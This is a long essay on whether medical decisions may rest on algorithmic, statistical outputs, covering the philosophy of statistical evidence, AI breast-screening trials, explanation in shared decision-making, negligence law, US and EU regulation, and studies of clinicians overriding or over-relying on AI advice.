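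Lotteries raise a similar puzzle that doesn't involve guilt. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be almost certain that it has lost, but many philosophers deny that she knows this before she sees the result. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, compares her with a ticket holder who reads the winning number in a newspaper that very occasionally misprints it. Many people think that the reader knows her ticket has lost, even if a misprint is as unlikely as a win.

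Holm extends the argument to algorithms with an example about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A country with too few eye specialists has local clinics run an algorithm on images of patients' retinas. Harry, who has diabetes, scores 2 out of 10. Two in ten patients with images like his have the disease, so the algorithm classifies him as healthy and he doesn't see a specialist. Adapted to this case, Holm's argument has four premises:

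1. The specialist examination should go to patients who have the disease, so having the disease is what gives a patient a claim to it.
2. Whoever decides must therefore have a justified belief about whether the patient has the disease.
3. Purely statistical evidence cannot justify such a belief.
4. The algorithm's output is purely statistical evidence.

If all four are true, nobody should make the decision on the output alone.

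The first premise is plausible, because Harry's need for treatment depends on his eyes and would stay the same if the clinic lost his images.

For the second, Holm relies on Lara Buchak's account of blame. Suppose a phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Jake is probably the thief, but it would be wrong to blame him on that evidence. It would also be odd to blame him slightly less than a proven thief because he is only 91% likely to have done it. How much blame someone deserves depends on how bad the act was, so anyone blaming Jake must first settle whether he did it. Holm thinks allocating a medical examination works the same way.

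One defence of the third premise comes from Martin Smith, who argues that evidence justifies a belief only if the belief's being false despite the evidence would need a special explanation. A lottery ticket's winning needs no such explanation, because some ticket had to win, but a newspaper's printing the wrong number does. False flags are more like winning tickets, because a score of 10 usually turns out to be a false flag. Some wrong dismissals are more like misprints. When an older version of Transpara gave low scores to clearly visible cancers, the researchers looked for a reason.

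### Would the output have differed had she been healthy?

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explain the legal cases with a counterfactual test. A belief passes if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. An eyewitness who saw Hank hit the guard would probably not have reported this if Hank hadn't done it, whereas the figure of 99 in 100 would have made Hank just as suspect even if he were the innocent one. Philosophers call this property sensitivity, which is different from the sensitivity of a medical test.

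The test helps examine Holm's fourth premise because algorithms differ in the information they use. Suppose a tool uses only a woman's age and postcode, and that (unrealistically) 7% of the women it flags have cancer, as with a Transpara score of 10. One of the flagged women has a tumour. If it had never grown, her age and postcode would be the same, and the tool would still have flagged her. By contrast, a score based on her own mammogram would probably have been lower without the tumour, because the image would have lacked the mass that the software marked.

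MASAI's interim data give a rough idea of how much lower. About 85% of the women with a detected cancer scored 10, compared with 6.8% of the other women. In odds form,

odds of cancer after a 10 = odds before × P(10 | cancer) / P(10 | no cancer).

The odds before were 244 to 39,446, or 0.0062. Multiplying them by the ratio of about 12.6 gives odds of 0.078, a probability of 7.2%. The score therefore responds well to cancer, and the 7.2% is low because so few women had cancer. A true flag can pass the counterfactual test even though most flags are false. The result is only approximate for one woman, since someone with suspicious-looking calcifications might score 10 with or without a tumour.

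The test also distinguishes Transpara's dismissals from those of the program that clears everybody. That program would certainly have cleared a dismissed woman even if she had had cancer. Transpara would give scores of 1 to 7 to between 2% and 22% of women with cancer, depending on how many of the 62 expected interval cancers had low scores. A correct dismissal by Transpara therefore usually passes the test, but it may fail if the cancer the woman could most easily have had is one that doesn't show on a mammogram.

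So the fourth premise is true of the postcode tool but doubtful for a good imaging tool, because the imaging tool's output is more like an eyewitness report than a head count in a prison yard. Holm would reply that an image score still only places a patient among people with similar images. But an eyewitness report also gets its weight from how often such reports are right. The two kinds of evidence differ in whether they depend on the fact in question, and an image can depend on a tumour in a way that a postcode cannot.

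Using the patient's own scan doesn't guarantee this dependence. Vandenburgh describes a network that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its developers had taken the images of infected and uninfected patients from different collections, which differed in how much space showed above the shoulders. The network used such differences as a shortcut. It performed worse when researchers combined healthy lungs with backgrounds typical of infected patients. Even when this network correctly diagnosed Covid-19, it might therefore have given the same diagnosis if the patient had been healthy.

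Vandenburgh prefers a related condition called safety. A belief is safe if it is true in all the similar situations in which the person would form it. A network that mistakes SARS for Covid-19 can give safe diagnoses where SARS is almost unknown, but in a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses could easily have been wrong. Safety therefore depends on the hospital as well as the software. Philosophers don't agree on how to measure similarity between situations, and Vandenburgh shows that comparing images pixel by pixel doesn't work, because moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels but hardly changes the situation.

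Chiao proposes a test based on error rates that hospitals can measure. It uses sensitivity and specificity over many cases, as for a medical test, rather than asking what would have happened in one case. The program that clears every woman would fail because its sensitivity is zero. The postcode tool might pass if cancer were much more common in some places than others. The result also depends on the population. The rule "anyone who was in the yard is guilty" has a specificity of zero among the 100 prisoners, because the only innocent one was in the yard. If the suspects also included 9,900 innocent townspeople who weren't in the yard, the rule's specificity would be above 99.9%.

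### Blame and care

Even if the third and fourth premises are true, accuracy may matter more than having the right kind of evidence. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts only on evidence philosophers approve of, or one that uses less respectable evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the more accurate system. They still oppose convicting people on statistics alone, because of how it affects incentives. A prisoner who will be convicted for having been in the yard, whatever he does there, has less reason to stay out of the fight. This objection doesn't apply to breast screening, because expecting a scan to be flagged doesn't make a tumour grow.

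Refusing to rely on statistics can also be unjust. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, describes workers who developed mesothelioma, an often fatal disease, after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. Under a medical theory popular at the time, a single fibre could cause the disease, so nobody could prove which employer was responsible. Every claim would have failed under the usual rules, and British courts eventually made exceptions. Ross argues that a rule against relying on statistics alone favours defendants over people who have been harmed. A similar rule in medicine could leave a patient without an examination because the only sign of danger was a score.

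Chiao adds that nobody can avoid generalizing. A judge who refuses bail because a defendant is unemployed and has a drug problem is generalizing about people with those characteristics, just as a risk score does, but usually nobody has checked the judge's generalizations against outcomes. A radiologist who recalls a woman because masses with spiky edges are often malignant is generalizing too.

Holm's argument is weakest, at least in medicine, where it moves from blame to care. Convicting Hank condemns him for something he may not have done, whereas recalling a woman for more images accuses her of nothing. The recall is meant to find out whether she has cancer, so her doctor can't need a justified belief about that before ordering it. The second premise is therefore false for examinations, although it is more plausible for a mastectomy, which surgeons don't perform based on a score alone.

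This also suggests a different explanation of Harry's case, that the threshold for referral was too high. Holm assumes a threshold that makes as many classifications correct as possible, so a patient with a 20% chance of a blinding disease counts as healthy. Most doctors would think 20% was ample reason for an examination. A clinic could set a much lower threshold and still refer patients on statistical evidence alone.

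Holm finds it hard to accept that his argument would forbid automated screening for retinopathy. He concludes that the statistical nature of an output is a reason not to rely on it alone, but that gains in efficiency or accuracy may outweigh this reason if those who introduce the system openly justify the trade-off.

Dismissals are harder to defend in this way, because clearing a woman usually ends the investigation until the next screening round. Vandenburgh argues that people should stop inquiring only when they know the answer, and a success rate, like the odds in a lottery, may not be enough for knowledge. Applied strictly, this standard would also rule out ordinary screening, because no radiologist can know that a woman has no tumour too small or faint to see. In MASAI's control group, 93 women had interval cancers even though two radiologists had read every mammogram. A radiologist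 can check that the image shows nothing suspicious, but a low AI score doesn't show that anyone has checked.

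## The clinician's duty to judge the individual case

In its summary for Transpara, the FDA warns physicians not to decide on the tool's analysis alone, but it doesn't say what else they owe the patient. A radiologist who sees a score of 10 has a duty to check whether the evidence behind the score applies to her patient. Someone must also take account of what the patient wants, and someone must be able to answer for the decision afterwards. Doctors often call these three duties "clinical judgement", but they require different information, much of it unrelated to how the tool reached its output.

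### Checking whether the evidence applies

The duty to check the evidence is part of the definition of evidence-based medicine. Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Evidence based medicine*, defined it as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in decisions about individual patients. They were replying to critics who feared that managers would use research to cut costs and dictate treatment. They argued that research can inform a clinician's expertise but never replace it, because it takes expertise to decide whether even excellent evidence applies to a particular patient. Expertise alone is not enough either, since a doctor who ignores research soon goes out of date.

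They also said that different questions need different kinds of evidence. Randomized trials are best for finding out whether a treatment works. To learn how accurate a diagnostic test is, a doctor needs a study of people who might have the disease that compares their test results with whether they actually have it. By that standard, MASAI's main result is evidence about a way of organising screening. To interpret one woman's score of 10, the radiologist needs the cancer rates for each score.

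This editorial defines good practice but doesn't show that doctors are good at judging when evidence applies. Dawid's warning about overconfident clinical judgement is relevant to that gap. Still, a radiologist who acts on a score of 10 without asking whether it fits her patient is not practising evidence-based medicine, no matter how large the trial that tested the tool.

Most of the clinician's checks are fairly ordinary. She has to check whether the software is the version the researchers tested, whether the patient resembles the women they studied, and whether the tool has marked a metal clip or a spot that has looked the same for years. She can do all of this without knowing why the network produced a 10.

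### Weighing the patient's values

Even if a tool were never wrong, the clinician would still have to consider the patient's values. Holm imagines a patient called Hannah, who might refuse a treatment because it would end an activity she loves or because her religion forbids it. A decision about her treatment has to take into account what matters to her, and the clinician cannot learn that from statistics.

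In screening, much of this weighing happens before anyone reads the image. A programme that recalls every woman whose risk is above 2% has already decided, for all of them, how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one cancer. The radiologist usually doesn't meet the woman. The woman's own values matter more when she decides about a biopsy or treatment, and philosophers have argued that she needs an explanation of the output for such decisions.

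### Does a shared decision require an explanation of the output?

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes shared decision-making as a process in which patient and clinician discuss the options and their likely results, then choose the one that best fits the patient's informed preferences. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that opaque tools make this impossible. They assume a future network that is more accurate and reliable than any doctor and draws on more information. A doctor who knows of such a network should normally follow it, just as a general practitioner defers to a specialist on MRI scans. But if nobody can tell why the network recommends something, the doctor who follows it can't explain her own advice, and the patient can't make an informed choice.

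Bjerring and Busch give the example of a patient called Mary. A network that draws on hundreds of variables puts her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. She asks why her risk is so high, and her doctor can only reply that the network is very accurate. In a second version, the network ranks treatments by their likelihood of success and places removing both breasts well ahead of chemotherapy and hormonal treatment. The doctor can tell Mary the odds and side effects of each option, but Bjerring and Busch think this is not enough. They argue that if Mary strongly prefers the hormonal treatment, she is entitled to know why the network rates it so poorly. Holm bases his own case for explanations on the surgery example.

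Whether Mary needs an explanation of the output depends on what she would do with it. Suppose that, in the network's training data, doctors had given hormonal treatment mainly to women who were too frail for surgery. The low odds would then partly reflect those women's frailty, so they should not deter Mary, who is otherwise healthy. Her doctor needs to know this, but a list of the variables that most influenced the output might not reveal it. The doctor would do better to ask how the developers compared the treatments, and whether they used randomized trials or ordinary records. These questions are about the evidence, so they have answers even if the network is opaque.

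Mary also needs to know what "success" means. Suppose that 90% of women like her are alive ten years after the operation, and 87% ten years after hormonal treatment. She might gladly accept the difference to keep her breasts. If only 50% were alive after hormonal treatment, she probably wouldn't. To choose, she needs the odds of each outcome she cares about, for each option. She can't decide from a ranking of the options, and an account of the network's reasoning wouldn't help.

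*The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* supports this reading, although it sets a demanding standard for doctors. According to the paper, doctors must understand how the patient's condition creates a need for each possible intervention, understand the benefits, harms and trade-offs, and convey them clearly. These requirements all concern the options. Doctors must also trust the source of the evidence, including the reasoning involved, but this requirement is meant to ensure that the information is relevant and adequate, so it belongs with the duty to check the evidence.

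Bjerring and Busch anticipate the comparison with drugs whose workings nobody can explain. They reply that a doctor who prescribes such a drug can still tell the patient who took part in the trials, how researchers tested the drug and how large the effect was. A network, they say, might instead rely on a combination of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that would make no sense to anyone. This reply compares facts about the drug's trials with the features the network uses, but a well-tested AI tool has trials too. A doctor can tell a patient who took part in MASAI and how often a score of 10 turned out to be cancer. If such facts are enough for an informed choice about an unexplained drug, it is hard to see why they are not enough for an unexplained output.

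Part of the argument still holds. Mary may want to know why this is happening to her, and a doctor who can tell her should. Bjerring and Busch also worry that patients will distrust advice that nobody can explain and refuse the treatment most likely to help them. Doctors would then have to choose between recommending that treatment and recommending one the patient will accept. These are good reasons to prefer a tool whose advice can be explained, other things being equal, but they don't show that a choice made without an explanation is uninformed.

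A post on a BMJ blog defends a stronger requirement. It argues that a decision must be well grounded as well as turn out well, and that an inexplicable output may ground a particular decision poorly even if the algorithm is generally reliable. In its example, it is wrong to serve a guest petrol instead of whiskey, and also wrong to serve a glass that you have good reason to believe contains petrol, even if it contains whiskey. The example shows that grounds matter, but a host who pours from a sealed bottle labelled "whiskey" has good grounds without knowing how the distillery filled it. She would lose those grounds if the liquid smelled of petrol, just as a radiologist loses hers when she sees that the tool has marked a clip.

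Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, takes a middle position that combines validation in real clinics with practical but incomplete explanations that help a doctor and patient decide together. This is sensible if the explanations cover the options and what their odds are based on. It is still uncertain whether AI helps patients and doctors share decisions at all. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes one review of 39 publications that were too varied to yield an overall estimate of the effect. In a second review, of 26 studies, patients often found AI decision aids understandable and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information and omitted risk factors.

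### Negligence and statistically superior tools

The duty to answer for a decision has legal consequences. In English law, a doctor is negligent if she fails to act reasonably, but a reasonable decision can still turn out to be wrong. In the leading case, *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because the staff had neither given him relaxant drugs nor restrained him. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions, and the court did not find the defendants negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what they had done. In *Bolitho* (1997), the court added that such an opinion must have a logical basis, so a doctor can't defend a practice that lacks one by showing that her colleagues do the same.

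In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that a doctor has no legal duty to rely on a tool just because it makes fewer mistakes than the average doctor. If she rejects its output and turns out to be wrong, that alone does not make her negligent. The tool's published accuracy may not hold for her patients, and the tool may not be better than she is. A claimant would have to show that the tool's superiority was decisive for this patient and this doctor, which is rarely possible. Berz also quotes a different view from Michael Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would come to require superior machines in some areas of diagnosis.

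Berz explains that the law holds every doctor to the standard of an ordinary skilled practitioner, so a below-average radiologist can't use her own lack of skill as a defense. The point about this particular doctor therefore mostly helps doctors who are unusually good. The point about this particular patient is stronger, because average accuracy can be high even when there are many errors in patients like this one.

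Berz still thinks doctors can have a duty to use an AI tool when regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance in England) has endorsed it, and its developers have disclosed enough about it. Berz divides this disclosure into two kinds. Pre-deployment transparency covers what doctors need to know before adopting a tool, such as its intended use, the origin of its training data and the limits of its performance. Post-deployment interpretability lets the doctor understand, in clinical terms, why the tool made a particular recommendation for a particular patient. If the tool estimates a 0.72 risk of malignancy, for example, the screen might also show which features raised the estimate, how uncertain it is, and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data.

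Pre-deployment transparency supports a duty to use the tool, but a duty to follow one of its outputs also requires interpretability. If a tool meets the conditions for use, a doctor who leaves it switched off has to give a reason. It is acceptable to say that the patient refused or is unlike those the tool was designed for, but vague unease about AI is not enough. If the outputs are also interpretable, a doctor who rejects one should be able to give a clinical reason. This need not be a burden for radiologists. Those in MASAI cleared most women with a risk score of 10, and "the mark is on a biopsy clip" is enough of an explanation.

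Following a tool can also be negligent. Berz imagines a doctor who orders no further tests because an AI tool has failed to flag a brain tumour, which then grows until the harm is irreversible. If NICE had recommended the tool, the doctor would start with a good defence, but it would weaken if the tool was not meant for such patients or if other findings pointed to a tumour. Berz thinks the doctor may have a duty to investigate further when a mistake could be grave and the output comes with no intelligible reason. It would be reasonable to rely even on an unexplained output if an examination or a laboratory test independently confirmed it.

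The doctor should also record the tool's output and how she weighed it. In *Keefe*, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments, and the court viewed its case with scepticism because the employer had helped create the gap in the evidence. Berz expects courts to treat missing AI records similarly where someone had a duty to keep them. But in *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court drew no adverse inference from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it.

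Doctors must tell patients about risks that a reasonable person would consider significant, and this duty may extend to AI. Berz argues that a doctor may have to tell a patient if a tool is known to work less well for a group the patient belongs to. The duty may not arise if researchers have never tested the tool in that group. Patients are also entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment. But Berz doubts that they should have to settle a disagreement between their doctor and a tool, since they usually can't assess either. A second doctor is better placed to settle it.

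Judges may not accept all of this argument about how they should extend older cases to AI. Its most doubtful step is requiring single outputs to be interpretable, because an explanation is only worth requiring if it helps doctors tell right outputs from wrong ones. Berz accepts that explanations and confidence scores can overwhelm or mislead doctors.

### The American test of independent review

US law has a test that sounds very like a duty to judge each case, but it serves a different purpose. A statute of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in its final form in January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four criteria:

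1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

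The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating which patients the software is for and which inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, with enough detail for a doctor to judge whether the data represent her own patients. The output should alert her to missing or unexpected data about the patient. The agency adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient helps doctors. A doctor needs most of this information to check whether evidence applies to her patient.

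Transpara fails the first criterion because it analyses images, so the FDA regulates it as a device whether or not radiologists can review its reasoning. A program could be exempt if it used a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status in her records to suggest that her doctor consider more frequent mammograms. The agency thus leaves some software to doctors if they can check its recommendations themselves, and oversees software that they can't check. The test sets the limit of the FDA's authority, not how a radiologist should use Transpara. The guidance is not binding.

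According to the FDA, software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of a recommendation, and hurry makes automation bias worse. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, either by following bad advice or by failing to act because no alert appeared. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease might therefore be exempt, while software that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours is not. The law firm Covington notes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency previously discussed urgency under the third criterion and still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

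### Oversight and explanation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, including transparency, record-keeping and human oversight. Most AI medical devices are high-risk because an independent body has to assess them before they go on sale, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and disregard or override an output. Hospitals and other users must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, according to Berz.

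These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act, and the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products now take effect on 2 August 2028. The rules for stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, take effect on 2 December 2027. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the European Parliament's research service updates. The rules for devices may change again, because the European Commission has proposed handling most AI requirements through medical device law.

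The Act also contains a right to explanation, but a woman recalled after a Transpara score probably can't use it. Article 86, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, whereas medical devices become high-risk under Annex I. Even where the right applies, it only entitles the person to learn what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could probably satisfy this without explaining why the network gave the image a 10. It could say that the software marked an area, a radiologist agreed that it looked suspicious, and the programme recalls women with such findings.

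### Is a duty to review every output worth having?

A duty to review outputs doesn't protect patients if reviewers can't find the errors. In the Norwegian study of interval cancers, 12 of the 19 screening images with low scores showed no sign of cancer even in hindsight. Reviewing those 12 images again would not have helped the women, and any review uses radiologists' time that the tool was meant to save.

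In MASAI, AI reduced readings by 44% even though a radiologist still looked at every image. A duty to have one person look at each image would therefore preserve this reduction, but it would rule out the larger one from leaving images with low scores unread. If the interim pattern held for the whole AI group, about 40,700 women had scores of 1 to 7. Leaving their images unread would have increased the reduction from 44% to about 81%, but would have missed roughly 8 of the 338 cancers detected at screening.

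Negligence law has a rough way to weigh such costs, which Berz traces to the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is worth taking if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Berz objects that opaque tools make these quantities too uncertain to use. For reading low-scored mammograms, however, MASAI gives a fair estimate of P, about one in 5,000. Reading them is worthwhile if missing a cancer at screening is more than 5,000 times as bad as the burden of one reading. At a minute per reading, that is about 85 hours of a radiologist's time for each cancer found.

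A rich country with enough radiologists may well consider specialist review worth the time. The country where Harry had his eyes scanned had too few specialists to see everyone, so requiring one to review every image could leave many patients with no examination. Whether a programme should require review therefore depends partly on what else its doctors could do with the time.

The estimate of one in 5,000 also assumes that radiologists keep looking carefully. A radiologist who knows that an image has a low score, and almost never finds cancer in such images, may start to approve them at a glance. The programme would then be paying for a careful review without getting one. Whether doctors improve on a tool's accuracy when they override it is a separate question that needs evidence from practice.

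Review is most useful when the doctor has information that the tool didn't use. A radiologist can compare today's image with an earlier one or find out that the woman has a lump, but she can't usefully repeat the network's calculations. A duty to use such extra information is narrower than a duty to verify every output, and a clinic can reasonably expect its staff to fulfil it. It also fits the standard in *Bolam*. A radiologist who cleared one of the 12 Norwegian women whose images showed nothing would have a strong defence, but it would be much harder to defend seeing a mass with spiky edges and clearing the woman because the score was 3.

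## When a clinician should override the tool

The best-known example of information that a prediction leaves out is a broken leg. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians with statistical formulas in the 1950s, imagined a formula that predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home, however good the formula's record is.

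An override is a clinician's decision to act against the tool's output. Meehl's case shows that one can be justified when the observer has information that the prediction doesn't already reflect and knows how it bears on the outcome. She would have nothing to add if the formula already included injuries. Knowing only that the man had bought a new coat wouldn't be enough either, because although the formula lacked that information, she couldn't tell whether it made him more or less likely to go to the cinema.

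The metal clip case at Johns Hopkins meets both conditions, because the score didn't reflect that the marked spot was metal, and the radiologist knew that a clip is not a tumour.

### Working out an override

Most medical evidence is weaker than a broken leg, so the radiologist has to judge how far it should move the figure. This is easiest in odds. For a woman with a score of 10 in MASAI, the odds of a detected cancer were 0.078, a probability of about 7%. Suppose the spot that the tool marked looks the same on a mammogram from several years ago. Suppose also that unchanged spots are a tenth as common among flagged women with cancer as among flagged women without it. This figure of 0.1 is a likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

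0.078 × 0.1 = 0.0078, a probability of about 0.8%.

If the clinic recalls women whose risk is above 2%, the radiologist should clear this woman. But the same earlier scan doesn't justify clearing every woman with a score of 10, because some flags are much stronger than others.

| Output | Share with a detected cancer | Share if the spot is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with the label for the most suspicious 1% | 27.8% | 3.7% |
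| Any 10 | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| 10 without the label | 3.0% | 0.3% |

The ratio of 0.1 is an assumption and may be too low. In the Norwegian review of cancers with low scores, radiologists did not class five of the 24 as new or developing, so those five may not have changed. If a fifth of flagged cancers also looked unchanged, the ratio would be at least 0.2. At 0.2, a woman with a score of 10 would have about a 1.5% chance of cancer, and the radiologist could still clear her. The same is true for any ratio up to about 0.26, so the radiologist needs only a rough idea of how strong the evidence is.

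To override the tool when it dismisses an image, a clinician needs evidence that points to cancer. At most 2.2 in 1,000 women with scores of 1 to 7 were diagnosed with cancer within two years. To raise that risk to 2%, a finding would have to be at least nine times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. A visible mass with spiky edges probably meets that threshold easily, but a vague feeling that the image looks odd probably doesn't.

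### Counting the same evidence twice

The likelihood ratio has to describe women who have already received the same output:

odds after = odds given the output × P(unchanged | cancer, output) / P(unchanged | no cancer, output).

If the software has already used the earlier scan, the ratio is close to 1 and the scan adds almost no new information. Version 2.1.0 of Transpara compares a woman's images with earlier ones. Suppose today's image alone would put a woman's odds at 0.78 (a 44% risk), and the software lowers them to 0.078 (7.2%) because the spot is unchanged. A radiologist who notices the unchanged spot and multiplies the odds by 0.1 again will get a risk of 0.8%, about one-ninth of the correct figure, and will clear the woman.

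Evidence can also overlap even when the software hasn't used the earlier scan. Some harmless calcifications have a typical appearance and also stay the same for years. If their appearance has lowered the score, the score already reflects part of what the earlier scan would show, and the right ratio is between 0.1 and 1. To avoid double counting, the radiologist has to know which information the software uses, but not how it combines that information.

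### Formulas against clinicians

Meehl meant the broken leg as an exception, and the evidence he and others collected mostly favours formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compares clinical and mechanical prediction. In clinical prediction, someone thinks over the facts about a person informally, perhaps with colleagues. Mechanical prediction applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation, to those facts. Across 136 studies, the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate as the clinical one.

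*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a later meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), found that mechanical predictions were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians' predictions. Depending on the analysis, mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians' predictions were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the remaining studies, the difference was small.

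These comparisons set a clinician against a formula. They don't test a clinician who sees the formula's prediction and departs from it only when she knows something extra, so they don't refute the broken-leg case. They also test how well people combine facts, whereas much of a radiologist's skill is in noticing them. Once she notices that a spot is unchanged, she can leave the combining to the odds calculation, which is itself a mechanical method.

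But Meehl warned that people who are free to depart from a formula see broken legs too often. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, and 20 of its 100 mistakes involve a real broken leg. An observer who overrides only those 20 will be right 920 times. If she also overrides 100 other predictions for reasons unrelated to the outcome, about 92 of those predictions will have been right. Her total falls to 836, below the formula's 900. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding improves on a formula only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden.

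Radiologists sometimes override a tool well. In MASAI, they cleared most women with a score of 10, and they distinguished women with cancer from those without far better than the score alone did. However, a 10 in that trial was only a reason to look harder and didn't indicate a conclusion. Clinicians may find it harder to override a tool that suggests a diagnosis.

### Physicians who had a better model available

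The most cited trial of such advice tested a language model, a program that answers questions in ordinary prose. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The trial randomly assigned half of them to use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

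The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure why the model's advantage disappeared. Some physicians may have kept overriding good advice. But the researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts for the solo runs, while the physicians wrote their own. Many physicians may therefore never have seen an answer that would have scored 92%. The cases were also summaries that clinicians had prepared, so the trial didn't test whether GPT-4 could get the facts from a patient.

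The physicians took part in late 2023, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is out of date. Results for physicians working with AI have also been more favourable in later trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about what to do for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 percentage points higher than those without it. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working through a diagnosis with a clinician. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient. The paper cites recent evidence that benefits may be larger with training or a collaborative design, but it also reports a sign of over-reliance, the tendency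 to follow wrong outputs.

Under-reliance, or rejecting correct outputs, is also common. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that people distrust and override algorithmic advice in roughly 75% of studies, even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The same article cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

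### Physicians who received wrong advice

Researchers usually test whether physicians override wrong outputs by planting the errors themselves. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious an image is. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

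| Radiologists | Right category after a correct suggestion | Right category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. They had the same image as the supposed AI tool and no additional information about the patient, so they could only weigh their own reading against its suggestion. After ten correct suggestions in a row, it was reasonable to give the eleventh some weight.

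The table compares correct with wrong suggestions, so part of each fall reflects the help from correct ones. Other research suggests that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that wrong advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) found that feedback from an AI tool did not help radiographers and students when the tool was wrong. Real products make far fewer mistakes than the simulated one in the mammogram experiment, so these experiments show that clinicians are susceptible to wrong advice but not how often it misleads them in practice.

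A missing flag can mislead as well. Sánchez also reports a study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI marks. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the marks and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is directly relevant to dismissals, because a radiologist can override one only if she keeps searching an unmarked image.

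Training doesn't reliably prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

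Physicians who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors did not lower scores in those cases, the adjusted loss in the other three was about 28 points.

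The physicians didn't have to look at the recommendations, but about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group. Training may therefore have reduced the harm, but it didn't eliminate it.

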